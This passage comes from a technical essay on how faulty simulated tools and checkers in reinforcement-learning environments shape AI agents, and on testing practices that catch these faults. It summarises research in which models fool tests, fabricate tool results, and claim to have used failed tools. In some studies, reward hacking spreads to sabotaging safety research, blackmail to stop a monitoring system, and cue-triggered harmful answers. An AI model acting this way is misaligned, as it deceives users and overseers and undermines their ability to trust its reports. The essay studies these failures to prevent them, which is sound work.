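The crude double returns "ok" in all five cases. To see what this does to learning, consider a simplified formula for the direction in which reinforcement learning changes a policy:

$$\sum_h d(h) \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, A(h,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h).$$

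Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far in a rollout, and $d(h)$ is how often training reaches that point. The policy chooses the next action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid h)$, and $A(h,a)$ is the action's advantage. The last factor is the change to the model that makes the action more likely. If the double never refuses a call, $d(h)$ is zero for every history that contains a refusal. After a refusal, an agent could wait, correct the amount, switch services or stop, but the terms for these actions are all zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages them directly.

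An agent can still partly learn to check its arguments before a call, because it can do that in any rollout. If a customer who paid 50 euros claims to have paid 60, a correct checker rewards the attempts that look up the order and not those that trust the customer. But suppose the real service also requires a reason code from a fixed list, while the double ignores the code and the checker compares only amounts. Attempts with valid and invalid codes then earn the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to get the code right. Even where the reward does differ, a 0 after ten calls doesn't identify the faulty call, as a refusal from the tool would.

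### A program keeps its error handler

Suppose the shop's support program has code that passes a refused refund to a human. If the double never refuses a refund, no test runs that code, and a mistake in it can reach customers. But the tests don't remove or change the code.

A language model starts training with some ability to deal with refusals, because its earlier training data included error messages and people's reactions to them. It uses the same weights to respond to a refusal and to an "ok", so training on successes alone can change how it responds to both. The formula doesn't predict whether the change will be for better or worse.

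If the agent's earlier ability to recover from errors survives, the harm is limited. Suppose an error occurs in 5 per cent of live refund tasks, and the agent recovers from 30 per cent of these errors when practice would have raised this to 80 per cent. Without that practice, the agent fails an extra $0.05 \times (0.8 - 0.3)$, or 2.5 per cent, of all refund tasks. Unlike a rewarded shortcut, this loss doesn't grow during training unless training also lowers the 30 per cent recovery rate. A failure can still be serious, for example if the agent tells a customer that a refused refund is on its way.

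### A practitioner's example

Builders can introduce this fault just by trying to make an environment run smoothly. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W describes simulated services that return a default value instead of reporting a timeout when a call takes too long. The model learns that certain actions "always succeed instantly", and it never learns to retry. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, bases the account on five years of reading rollouts, but doesn't measure how often the fault occurs or how much worse the resulting agents are.

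Auriel W also suggests that developers whose environment fails more than 5 per cent of the time should repair it before blaming the model. This rule of thumb concerns breakdowns of the simulation itself, such as a crash or a leftover record from the previous rollout, and the advice is to exclude the affected rollouts from training. A simulated timeout that matches the real service's behaviour is part of the task, so the rule is compatible with including timeouts in training.

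### Recovery after an injected error

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how 21 models cope with several kinds of fault, using 199 short tasks from five older benchmarks. In one part, the test software always intercepts the first tool call and returns one of six errors: a timeout, a rate limit, a refused authorisation, a server error, an unreadable reply or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. The model then gets another turn and earns credit if it makes the correct call. These errors lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. Larger models weren't reliably better. Accuracy fell by 38 points for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, compared with 29 for the 8-billion version.

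Four of the results come from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, further trained in different ways. In this table, each score after an error is the ordinary score minus the reported drop.

| Further training | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy after an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
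| Reinforcement learning on examples with altered requests and tool descriptions | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The reward in the reinforcement-learning runs depended on whether the model named the right tool and parameters. None of the four versions practised recovering from a live tool error.

Imitation learning on clean data nearly eliminated the model's ability to recover from errors. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of data did much less damage. It lowered accuracy after an error by about 5 points in this model, 4 in a smaller Qwen model and 1 in a Llama model, while ordinary accuracy rose in all three. With only 199 distinct tasks, declines of this size could be chance, but they suggest that reinforcement learning on clean data mostly fails to teach recovery rather than destroying it.

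The last row is evidence against the strong claim. Zhou and colleagues replaced the clean examples with ones that contained typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool names, but no failed calls. The resulting model still recovered more often than the one trained on clean examples. In 1,194 tests with an injected error, it failed 702 times instead of 808, and gave up without making a second call 240 times instead of 380. Training on other difficulties evidently made it more persistent, so an agent can partly learn to recover from errors without encountering one in training. The improvement closed only about 27 per cent of the gap between results with and without errors.

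This benchmark also measures whether a model keeps going more than whether it understood the error. A second call with slightly different arguments usually counted as wrong, although changing them might be a reasonable response to a message that a parameter is no longer valid. A model that repeated a correct call after a refused authorisation earned full credit, but a real service would probably refuse the call again.

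### Agents that invent an answer

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do when they don't recover from errors. They built 12 simulated tools for looking up places in Beijing and their phone numbers, ticket prices and distances. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate recorded solutions in which every call had succeeded, and another by reinforcement learning with tools that returned a basic error code when a call failed. On ordinary tasks, the untrained model answered 29 per cent correctly, the imitation-trained copy 82 per cent and the copy trained by reinforcement learning 91 per cent.

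The researchers then made tools fail. In one example, the agent asked for the distance between two points and received only a message that the tool was unavailable. The imitator reported that it had used the tool and gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The reinforcement learner acknowledged the failure but assumed a distance of 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise" and gave that as its answer. In other attempts it correctly declined to answer.

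The error codes in its training don't seem to have been enough to teach the agent to stop, and the reward explains why. It gave 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format. Every training task had an answer, so an agent that declined in the right format got only 0.2. If it guessed in the right format instead, with probability $g$ of being right, it got $0.2 + 0.8g$ on average, which is never less. To teach an agent to stop, an environment needs some tasks that the agent can't complete and a checker that rewards the agent for recognising them.

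Lv and colleagues tested a remedy for the imitator by altering part of its training data. Some of the new examples contained a surprising reply followed by a successful correction. Others contained a fatal error followed by a refusal to answer, and a third group differed only in the names and descriptions of tools.

| Training examples | Change in accuracy when an error names a replacement tool | Refusals after a fatal error |
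|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −8.5% | 12.2% |
| Clean examples only | −45.3% | 0.2% |
| With corrections | −3.2% | 1.7% |
| With refusals | −36.5% | 99.2% |
| With all three alterations | −5.3% | 99.6% |

The original model's accuracy was low to begin with, so it had less room to fall in the first column. The change in its refusal rate is more telling, as clean examples reduced it from 12 per cent to almost nothing. The table also shows that recovering and stopping are separate skills, because examples of one barely improved the other. The model trained on all three alterations stayed within 10 per cent of its ordinary accuracy on the solvable tests, so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

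This remedy applies to imitation, and the researchers didn't test it with reinforcement learning. When they compared the two training methods, the reinforcement learner read error messages better than the imitator, but either its training method or its having seen error codes, which the imitator had not, could explain the difference.

Simulating the map service might itself have caused these failures, so Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with the live driving-distance service of Amap, a Chinese map provider, and trained both kinds of agent again on its replies. The imitator still ignored instructions to switch tools and almost never refused, and both agents still did worse when a tool returned nothing. This makes it less likely that simulated replies caused the results, but the check covered only one of the 12 tools and didn't compare a permissive service with a strict one.

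### Training with deliberate failures

One direct way to give an agent practice with errors is to make tools fail during reinforcement learning. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan did this with a 560-billion-parameter model. During training, tools sometimes failed, gave inconsistent replies or returned partial results, and simulated users were sometimes vague. Meituan began with mild disturbances, increased them as the model learned to cope, and kept every task solvable. It then used two tool-use benchmarks, τ²-bench and VitaBench, to compare the model with a version trained without the disturbances.

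| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without disturbances | Trained with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with disturbances | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with disturbances | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Smooth training raised the VitaBench score by 18.6 points under good conditions but by only 7.0 under bad ones. Adding disturbances to training raised those gains to 19.3 and 14.2 points, so it helped considerably without lowering the score on the ordinary tests. Smooth training didn't make the model worse under bad conditions. Its main drawback, as with the Qwen model's clean reinforcement learning, was that the model learned less about handling disturbances.

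The comparison doesn't separate the effect of failing tools from the effect of vague users, so some of the benefit may come from the vague users. Meituan's tools also run real code against a database, so they could probably reject an invalid call in both versions. If so, the experiment compares training on more failures with training on fewer, and an agent that had never seen an error might do worse than the middle column suggests.

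Meituan also kept some failed tool calls in the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. It included these calls as context but did not train the model to reproduce them, so the model could learn how to continue after a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

### When failures get in the way

Too many tool failures can slow learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips within a budget, using tools such as flight and hotel search. In some runs, each tool call, correct or not, had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. Failure rates of up to 5 per cent made little difference to the final results. At 10 per cent, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and completed fewer trips correctly at the end.

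In the examples from which the model first learned the task, an agent made an average of 9.2 calls per trip. At that number of calls, a failure rate of 10 per cent per call would cause at least one failure in about 62 per cent of rollouts, compared with 38 per cent at the lower rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that frequent failures stop the agent from completing trips, so it receives too few rewards to learn from. The wording of the error may have added to the problem, because an agent that believed the tool was unavailable would stop using it, although the next call would have worked nine times out of ten.

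No tools failed in any of this study's final tests, so the tests couldn't show whether training with disturbances had taught the agent to handle failures. Even the model trained at a 10 per cent disturbance rate, which did worse in these tests, might have coped better with an unreliable service. Meituan's results show that training with disturbances doesn't have to hurt performance. Meituan used a far larger model and introduced the disturbances gradually.

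### Random failures and refusals that the agent causes

A permissive refund double stays permissive when random failures are added. Suppose it rejects 5 per cent of all calls at random. A refund on an undelivered parcel still succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and so does a legitimate one. The agent can't learn from these failures that refunds must wait for delivery, because the failures don't depend on delivery. A faithful double would reject every refund on an undelivered parcel and normally accept legitimate ones, and the agent needs that difference to learn the rule.

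Random failures can teach the wrong response, because repeating the call usually works and training then rewards the agent for repeating it. If the real service refuses a refund because the parcel is still in the van, an agent that repeats the call will get the same refusal each time. After a timeout, repeating the call could refund the customer twice. An environment that includes both random failures and refusals, with the messages the real service would send, gives the agent a reason to read the message before deciding what to do.

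In most of the experiments above, the errors didn't depend on what the agent's call contained. Zhou and colleagues made every first call fail, and Wu and colleagues picked at random which calls would fail. Neither design can show whether an agent learns a service's rules from rejected calls.

Lv and colleagues came closer in one test, where they changed the distance tool to reject calls with the parameter "mode" set to 2, which had been correct in training, and to return a message asking for 3. In their example, the reinforcement learner changed the number and repeated the call. The imitator noted the new requirement but misread it as a statement about the two locations and looked up a telephone number. The agent's own argument caused the rejection, and changing it solved the problem. The researchers introduced this rule only in testing, so the example shows that an agent can follow a correction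 but doesn't show that it would remember the rule next time.

An agent can also ignore refusals that don't reduce its reward, as in the Maco-RL office tasks. The refund agent could request 60 euros, then 59, and so on until the service accepted 50. A checker that looked only at the final refund would give this the same reward as looking up the order.

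## Do habits learned from a faulty double spread and outlast its repair?

So far, the refund agent has misbehaved only on refunds, and only while its double was faulty. But a company may use the same model to rebook flights or write code, and its engineers will repair the double once they notice the missing rule. If a permissive double shapes the whole policy, the agent should also do worse on those other tasks, and repairing the double should not be enough to correct the agent's behavior.

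### Why a habit can spread

If a policy were a long table with one row for each situation, training on refunds would change only the refund rows. A language model uses the same weights for every task. Suppose that action $a$ in situation $h$ earned an advantage $A$, and that training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to make the action more likely. The log-probability of another action $a'$ in another situation $h'$ then changes by roughly

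$$\eta\, A\; \nabla \log \pi(a' \mid h') \cdot \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h).$$

The product of the two gradients is positive if the same change to the weights makes both actions more likely. Rewarding the agent for issuing a refund without looking up the order would then also make it more likely to rebook a flight without reading the fare rules. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each situation, the product is zero whenever the situations differ. It can also be close to zero in a language model that distinguishes the two situations well, for example by the names of the available tools. The habit then stays tied to the cues of the environment where the agent learned it.

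The formula covers one small update, and a training run makes hundreds, so only experiments can establish how far a habit spreads.

### From one kind of cheating to another

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained language models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model could change both the puzzle file and the test file, so it could earn the reward by making the puzzle easier or making the test accept anything. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended work. The puzzle involves no outside service, so the fault was in the checker.

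Before reinforcement learning, some of the models imitated about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2 per cent of these were cheats. Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of those two, but after imitating the solutions it went on to cheat on 96 per cent of the puzzles.

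The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary Python exercises from the HumanEval benchmark, showing them up to three tests per exercise and hiding the rest. Another language model looked for programs that just returned the answers the visible tests expected. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that did this was 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, up from 3 per cent before any training, and 41 per cent for a coding model of the same size, up from 4 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3 per cent after imitation and rose to 17 per cent only after reinforcement learning.

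On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had cheated almost entirely by disabling the test, but on the exercises the models wrote the expected answers into their programs. So they had carried over something more general than one trick. By analogy, an agent that has learned to refund without checking might take a different shortcut when it rebooks a flight.

Because the measure counts only programs that passed, it would also rise if the models became worse at honest programming. This is unlikely to explain much of the increase. If 4 of 100 passing programs were cheats at first and their number stayed the same, the number of honest ones would have to fall from 96 to about 6 for cheats to make up 41 per cent. Another experiment also suggests that rewarding cheating caused the increase. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for cheating on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated less on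 the exercises too, in 15 per cent of passing programs instead of 38.

### From cheating to wider misconduct

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported a more worrying kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained Claude models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose tests the models could fool. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to fool the tests also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. This kind of broad change after narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

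Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it for 24 updates per run on the 103 programming puzzles from *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests expect wrong answers, with a prompt that hinted at ways to get past the tests. Afterwards, an automated auditor held conversations with the model, and a judge scored them for eight kinds of misconduct. Two further scenarios gave the model a chance to misbehave, one by using blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and the other by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The researchers averaged the ten scores.

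In the five runs with the faulty environment and no countermeasure, average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. The score rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat, and it rose as the cheating began. Models trained on a patched version of the environment also scored lower. This is fairly good evidence that rewarded cheating, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misconduct.

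In some runs, the prompt also stated that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, which nearly removed the effect. These models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this remedy, called inoculation prompting, the most reliable of those they tried. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), that found no measurable benefit.

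They also trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers, to give it the same framing in advance. The model then gave favorable answers when asked about reward hacking, but after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no countermeasure. A model's answers about a habit are evidently a poor guide to how the habit will spread.

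### Does an honest mistake spread in the same way?

The success of inoculation prompting is a reason not to apply these findings directly to permissive doubles. If the same cheating leads to wider misconduct under one prompt but not another, the damage comes at least partly from the cheating's association with breaking rules. Zhang found no growth in rewarded errors with weak tests, and points out that the wrong programs in that study read as honest attempts and so lack this association. The experiment didn't test whether lacking it prevents wider misconduct.

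Refunding an undelivered parcel can also be an honest mistake. If the agent hasn't been told about the delivery rule and the double returns "ok", nothing in the rollout shows that the refund is forbidden. The agent may learn a bad refund policy without learning anything about cheating. But many shops put their rules in the agent's instructions. If those instructions forbid refunds before delivery and the double accepts them, training rewards the agent for breaking a rule it has just read, which is much closer to the programming experiments. A permissive double might therefore do more harm alongside a strict written policy than without one, though no experiment appears to have compared the two.

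A model may also begin by exploiting faulty tests unknowingly and come to do so knowingly as training continues. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that could be fooled in three ways, and gave the model no hints about them. At several points in training, they examined its reasoning about a fixed set of programs that passed these tests but failed a complete set. At update 40, the model's reasoning treated 82 per cent of the programs as correct. By update 200, that share had fallen to 14 per cent, and the model acknowledged in its reasoning that 74 per cent were wrong.

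The model could detect the difference because it had enough programming knowledge to evaluate a solution independently. A refund agent would need another source for the shop's rules, such as its instructions or the service's documentation.

Beigi and colleagues also asked saved copies of their models unrelated questions. The copies that were better at explaining how a wrong program could pass tended to give more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Both measures rose during training, so they could share a cause. But the explanations improved about 45 updates before harmful answers became common, which fits the idea that the first change leads to the second but doesn't prove it.

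### What remains after the reward is corrected

The same study contains the most direct test of persistence. Around update 180, when the model was cheating on the tests in 40 per cent of its rollouts, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward. One copy received its reward from the complete tests, much as an agent might continue training on a double that has been repaired to enforce the delivery rule. Its cheating rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 updates and later to 3 per cent. Honest solutions recovered to about 49 per cent.

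The behaviour therefore didn't last long once it was no longer rewarded, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the claim. But the model's understanding of the exploits hardly changed. The researchers measured this understanding by showing the model wrong programs that passed the faulty tests and asking whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it and why. The model answered all three questions well for about 73 per cent of the programs, both before and after the correction.

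After 80 updates with the correct reward, the researchers brought the faulty tests back. The cheating rate returned to 25 per cent in 22 updates, whereas it took 164 to reach that level when the model first learned to cheat. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be a second faulty double, or a new rule in the real service that nobody has added to the repaired double.

The faster return could have come from the cheating that remained, in 3 per cent of the model's rollouts, rather than from the retained understanding. In the exponential model used earlier for the late parcels, a shortcut that begins at 3 per cent reaches 25 per cent in less than a third of the time it would take from 0.01 per cent. None of the copies had stopped cheating entirely before being exposed to the faulty tests again, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

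The understanding is also useful, because a good code reviewer needs to recognise a wrong program that passes its tests. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can use it either to catch such programs or to write them. It becomes a problem when later training rewards the exploit again.

In another set of copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes. The models switched to the remaining one and, after 60 updates, were exploiting it in 49 to 61 per cent of rollouts. A partial repair can therefore redirect a habit without reducing it. If engineers add the delivery rule to the refund double but forget the limit on the amount, an agent that has learned to satisfy customers with easy refunds may start refunding too much.

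### Habits that stay tied to a cue

A habit can also seem to have gone because the tests don't contain the cue that triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversations. The model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked the same questions but told the model to put its answer into a piece of Python code, 22 per cent of its answers were harmful.

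Later training didn't reliably remove the connection. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations could pass the standard tests but still give harmful answers when the prompt resembled code. After inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled the one used in training could also bring the misconduct back, even if their meaning was the opposite.

These models learned by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller when the model itself produced the examples, as it does in reinforcement learning. But Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model that learned to cheat and was then trained further with human feedback.

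A habit that depends on cues from training is more worrying when the agent was trained on a test double. Users rarely reproduce the cues of most training environments, but a test double copies the interface of the real service. The live refund service has the same tool name, takes the same arguments and returns the same "ok", so the agent encounters the training cues every time it uses the service. A developer who checks the retrained agent only with general questions about honesty could get perfect results and still release an agent that refunds parcels in transit, so the check has to include refund calls.

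### Two habits that reached ChatGPT

OpenAI has documented a tool habit in ChatGPT. Beginning with GPT-5.1, its model sometimes used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this calculator hacking and classify it as a new form of reward hacking. In the ChatGPT conversations they sampled, it occurred in 11.0 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4.

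If training had rewarded the model for opening the browser regardless of what it did there, this would closely parallel an agent that earns its reward from any "ok". But Williams and colleagues don't identify the cause. Their figures show only that superficial tool use recurred over several releases, not that a faulty environment produced it or that each model inherited it from the last.

The researchers also tried to predict the habit before looking at GPT-5.4's live conversations, by having the model continue older ones in a simulated environment. This predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, about a twentieth of the real rate. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and live environments. A simulation can evidently reveal a tool habit and still badly underestimate how common it is.

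The cause of one harmless habit of style is much clearer. ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, and during training OpenAI rewarded answers that suited it. This reward favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions each as other responses, so the habit remained strongly tied to the personality.

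The habit also spread beyond the personality prompt. Mentions without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, although OpenAI applied the reward only with the prompt. A habit can therefore spread beyond its cue and still be far more common when the cue is present.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and the example answers it trained on already mentioned goblins and gremlins often. The new model mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, against mentioning them. The mentions were harmless, but a habit of issuing refunds too early could reach a new model the same way if developers reuse rollouts from a faulty environment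 as training examples.

### What a repair costs

If a programmer adds the delivery rule to the double in a test suite, the next run exposes the defect and the programmer can fix it. Adding the rule to a training environment changes only future rewards, so the policy continues to issue early refunds until its developers train it further or restore an earlier copy.

Further training can remove a habit quickly. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, 20 updates removed most of a habit that had developed over 180. But the reward must distinguish the bad behaviour from the good. On the number puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues could detect every cheat by checking whether the model had altered a file. Deducting a quarter to three quarters of the reward for a detected cheat reduced cheating to below 20 per cent of rollouts, even though a cheat still earned more than an honest failure. An early refund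 leaves no altered file, so somebody has to check the delivery date to tell it from any other refund.

Restoring an earlier copy removes the habit more thoroughly, but it also discards whatever the model has learned since. Beigi and colleagues' model reached its best true success rate, 49 per cent, near update 100. Going back there from update 180 would have lost 80 updates of training and produced a model about as good as the retrained one, with less understanding of the exploits. The developers would need to have kept that copy and to know when the trouble began. As in the worked example of the late parcels, they could not have detected the trouble from the reward, because the pass rate on the faulty tests rose to 86 per cent while true success fell to 12 per cent.

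An instruction is the easiest repair, but it can have side effects. When Khalifa and colleagues told their model during training not to change the tests, cheating fell quickly, but true success stabilised near 40 per cent with a mild instruction and dropped to zero with a strict one. Removing the cheats from o4-mini's solutions before the model imitated them worked better than any of these repairs. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the test was as easy to fool as before, and true success reached about 78 per cent.

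In one respect, a policy is easier to repair than a collection of programs. Programmers have to correct the refund bug in every program that contains it, whether that is one or 40, but if one agent handles refunds for 40 shops, its developers need to retrain it only once, though they then have to replace every copy in use.

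## Which testing practices carry over to training environments?

Correcting a double takes less work than retraining an agent, so developers have good reason to look for missing rules before training begins. Software testers have several ways to do this, and most also help in training. But each needs something extra, because an agent under selection pressure goes beyond the cases a tester thought of.

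### Contract tests

Developers run a contract test against both the double and the real service to confirm that they behave alike. For the refund double, such a test could create an order for 50 euros, leave the parcel in the van and request a refund. The service refuses, but the crude double returns "ok", so the test fails for the double. Trenk and Bly recommend these tests to protect against drift. In their view, a fake should give the same output as the service for any input and make the same changes to stored data, so a good test also looks up the order afterwards.

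Once a contract test has exposed a gap and developers have closed it, the agent can no longer earn reward from it. But gaps can remain in calls that no test includes. Suppose developers draw 300 calls at random from the untrained agent's rollouts, and the double and the service agree on all of them. The developers can then be about 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on less than 1 per cent of the calls that agent makes, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. A similar estimate for the shop's support program would hold as long as customers place the same kinds of orders, but the agent's becomes less reliable with every update, because training changes which calls it makes.

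Developers therefore need to keep sampling new calls during training. They can replay recent rewarded rollouts in the service's test mode, where no real money moves. In the late-parcels example, the shortcut makes up 7 per cent of all rollouts after 50 updates but 11 per cent of the rewarded ones. A sample of 50 rewarded rollouts would then have a 99.7 per cent chance of including at least one shortcut, while the true success rate has fallen by less than four points. Each replay has to start from the same orders and payments as the original rollout and repeat all of it. Developers should also compare the reasons given for a refusal, since the agent learns from them.

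In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a contract test on a language model that simulates tools. They gave the simulator the specifications of 20 tools from the benchmark ACEBench, which are ordinary programs, and compared its replies with the programs' replies on 161 calls, some of which broke a tool's rules. The simulator matched the programs on 151 calls, including every call to 14 of the tools. Most mismatches came from the order of the checks, such as whether a tool checks the user's login before or after the arguments. A difference in order can change the error message without making the simulator permissive. But ACEBench's programs are themselves doubles, so the comparison doesn't show how well the simulator matches a live service.

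### One fake from the service's owners

Trenk and Bly's advice that a service's own team should write and maintain its fake also applies to training. The refund team knows the refund service's rules, while an AI developer would have to guess them or read the documentation. A fake can also run as a separate server that programs in any language can call. The shop's test suites and training environment could then share one fake, and any rule the refund team added would apply in both.

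Trenk and Bly doubt that a fake is worth the upkeep if only a handful of people use it. The upkeep is easier to justify in training, where a single run can make a million calls. If a service's owners won't write a fake, Trenk and Bly suggest routing all calls to the service through one piece of code and faking that. Developers who train agents on another company's payment service will often be in this position. Their fake can only be as accurate as their knowledge of the service, so they depend more on contract tests.

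A shared fake also has a disadvantage under selection pressure. If it omits a rule, that rule is missing in every task, so the agent can use one shortcut everywhere, as with "python" in the arithmetic experiment. Developers should also avoid using the same fake for the final evaluation, or the agent will pass by exploiting the gap it learned in training. The service's test mode is a better choice.

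A fake needn't support every feature. Trenk and Bly recommend that it fail fast, raising an error as soon as a program uses an unsupported feature, so that the engineer knows to test another way. In training, no engineer reads each error. If a fake that doesn't support partial refunds returns an ordinary refusal, the agent may learn that partial refunds are impossible, and if it returns "ok", the fake is permissive. The environment should instead stop the rollout, leave it out of the update and report the call to the fake's owners. If this happens often, somebody has to add the feature so that the agent can practice partial refunds.

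### Checking each call before answering it

With strict validation, a double checks a call's arguments and the state of the order before it replies. In a test suite, this exposes a bad call as soon as the program makes it. In training, it stops the bad call from succeeding and gives the agent an error message to learn from.

Two recent simulators check calls in this way. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolEnv, a training environment with 50,011 tool interfaces. Fixed rules check that the tool exists and that the call contains the required arguments and matches the tool's formal description. This rule-based layer also injects occasional failures. A fine-tuned language model then writes replies to the valid calls. In SynthTools, a program checks the names and types of the arguments, and a language model then checks that they are consistent with one another and with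 the current state of the task, for example whether a flight still has seats. If a check fails, SynthTools returns an error describing the first problem.

ToolEnv and SynthTools would both reject a refund request with no order number. ToolEnv's rules would allow a refund for a parcel still in the van because the call has the right form, although the language model might still refuse it. SynthTools could refuse that refund if the tool's description stated the delivery rule and the task's data included the delivery status.

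Castellani and colleagues report 97 per cent accuracy on 698 simulated replies, but that figure is a poor guide to how well SynthTools rejects bad calls. In 498 cases, the call was valid and the simulator already had the correct result in the task's data. The simulator got 98 per cent of these right. The other 200 cases included calls it should have rejected, and the researchers checked these replies by hand and found 94 per cent correct. In a larger test without the easy cases, a language model judged 86 per cent of the replies correct. None of these figures separates wrongly accepted calls from other errors.

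The researchers tested each tool with 8 to 10 calls and kept it if the simulator made at most one mistake. This left 73,883 of the 85,447 tools. The threshold is reasonable for how they used the tools: another model solved tasks with them, and smaller models learned to imitate the solutions. The smaller models then did better on three tool-use benchmarks, one of which includes real services. Reinforcement learning needs a stricter threshold, because an agent can learn to exploit even one recurring mistake if it earns an easy reward.

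Yue and colleagues used reinforcement learning in ToolEnv to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on ToolBench, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, from 32 to 50 per cent. Training against simulated tools can therefore work well, but Yue and colleagues didn't test it without the validation rules, so we can't tell how much the rules contributed.

The safest addition to the refund double is to write the rules about money and delivery as ordinary code and leave only the less important ones to a language model. That code also needs the right data. In a SynthTools task about two returned items with defective screens, the agent has to refund $649.48 and restock the items. The published example lists the stock before and after the task, but to refuse a second refund, a validator would also need a record of the payment and of any earlier refund. Even with those records, the grader has to take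 refusals into account, as the rejected calls in the Maco-RL office tasks showed.

### Recorded responses

Testers can also record a real service's replies and replay them whenever the program makes the same calls. A recorded refusal has the service's own wording and follows rules that the developer may not know about. Replaying works well for a program that makes the same calls in every test, but an agent varies its calls. If recordings cover 95 per cent of them, a rollout of ten calls has about a 60 per cent chance of staying within the recordings, assuming the calls are independent. That chance can fall further as training changes the agent's behaviour.

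A store that looks up replies by arguments alone would also return "ok" for a second full refund on the same order. Including the order's history in the lookup prevents this but makes exact matches rarer.

ToolEnv combines recordings with a simulator. Yue and colleagues collected 747,226 pairs of requests and replies, kept 241,949 after cleaning, and used those to fine-tune the language model that answers new calls. The cleaned pairs cover at most 11,955 distinct tools, so more than three quarters of the tools in the library have no example. Some pairs also seem not to come from live services, since 10,000 come from Simia, an environment that Castellani and colleagues classify as simulated by a language model.

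To save computation, ToolEnv also stores and reuses the simulator's replies. This can turn an occasional error into a systematic one. If the simulator wrongly accepts a certain early refund one time in five and the environment stores that "ok", every later attempt at the same call succeeds. StableToolBench's store carries the same risk, but in training the agent can learn to exploit the error. Developers can limit the problem by labelling which replies came from the real service and rechecking any simulated "ok" that appears in many rewarded rollouts.

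The environment must also handle calls that nobody recorded. The best option is to send the call to the service's test mode and add the reply to the recordings. If that isn't possible, a simulator with strict validation can answer, or the environment can stop the rollout as it would for an unsupported feature. Reusing the reply from the most similar recorded call is risky because employees mostly request refunds that they know the service will allow, so the closest match to a forbidden refund is probably a successful one.

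### Fuzzing and mutation testing

Fuzzing, or feeding software large numbers of odd inputs, comes closest to what an exploring agent does, because nobody has to think of each case in advance. For the refund double, a fuzzer could vary amounts, dates, delivery states and the order of calls, then send each sequence to both the double and the service's test mode to find calls that only the double accepts.

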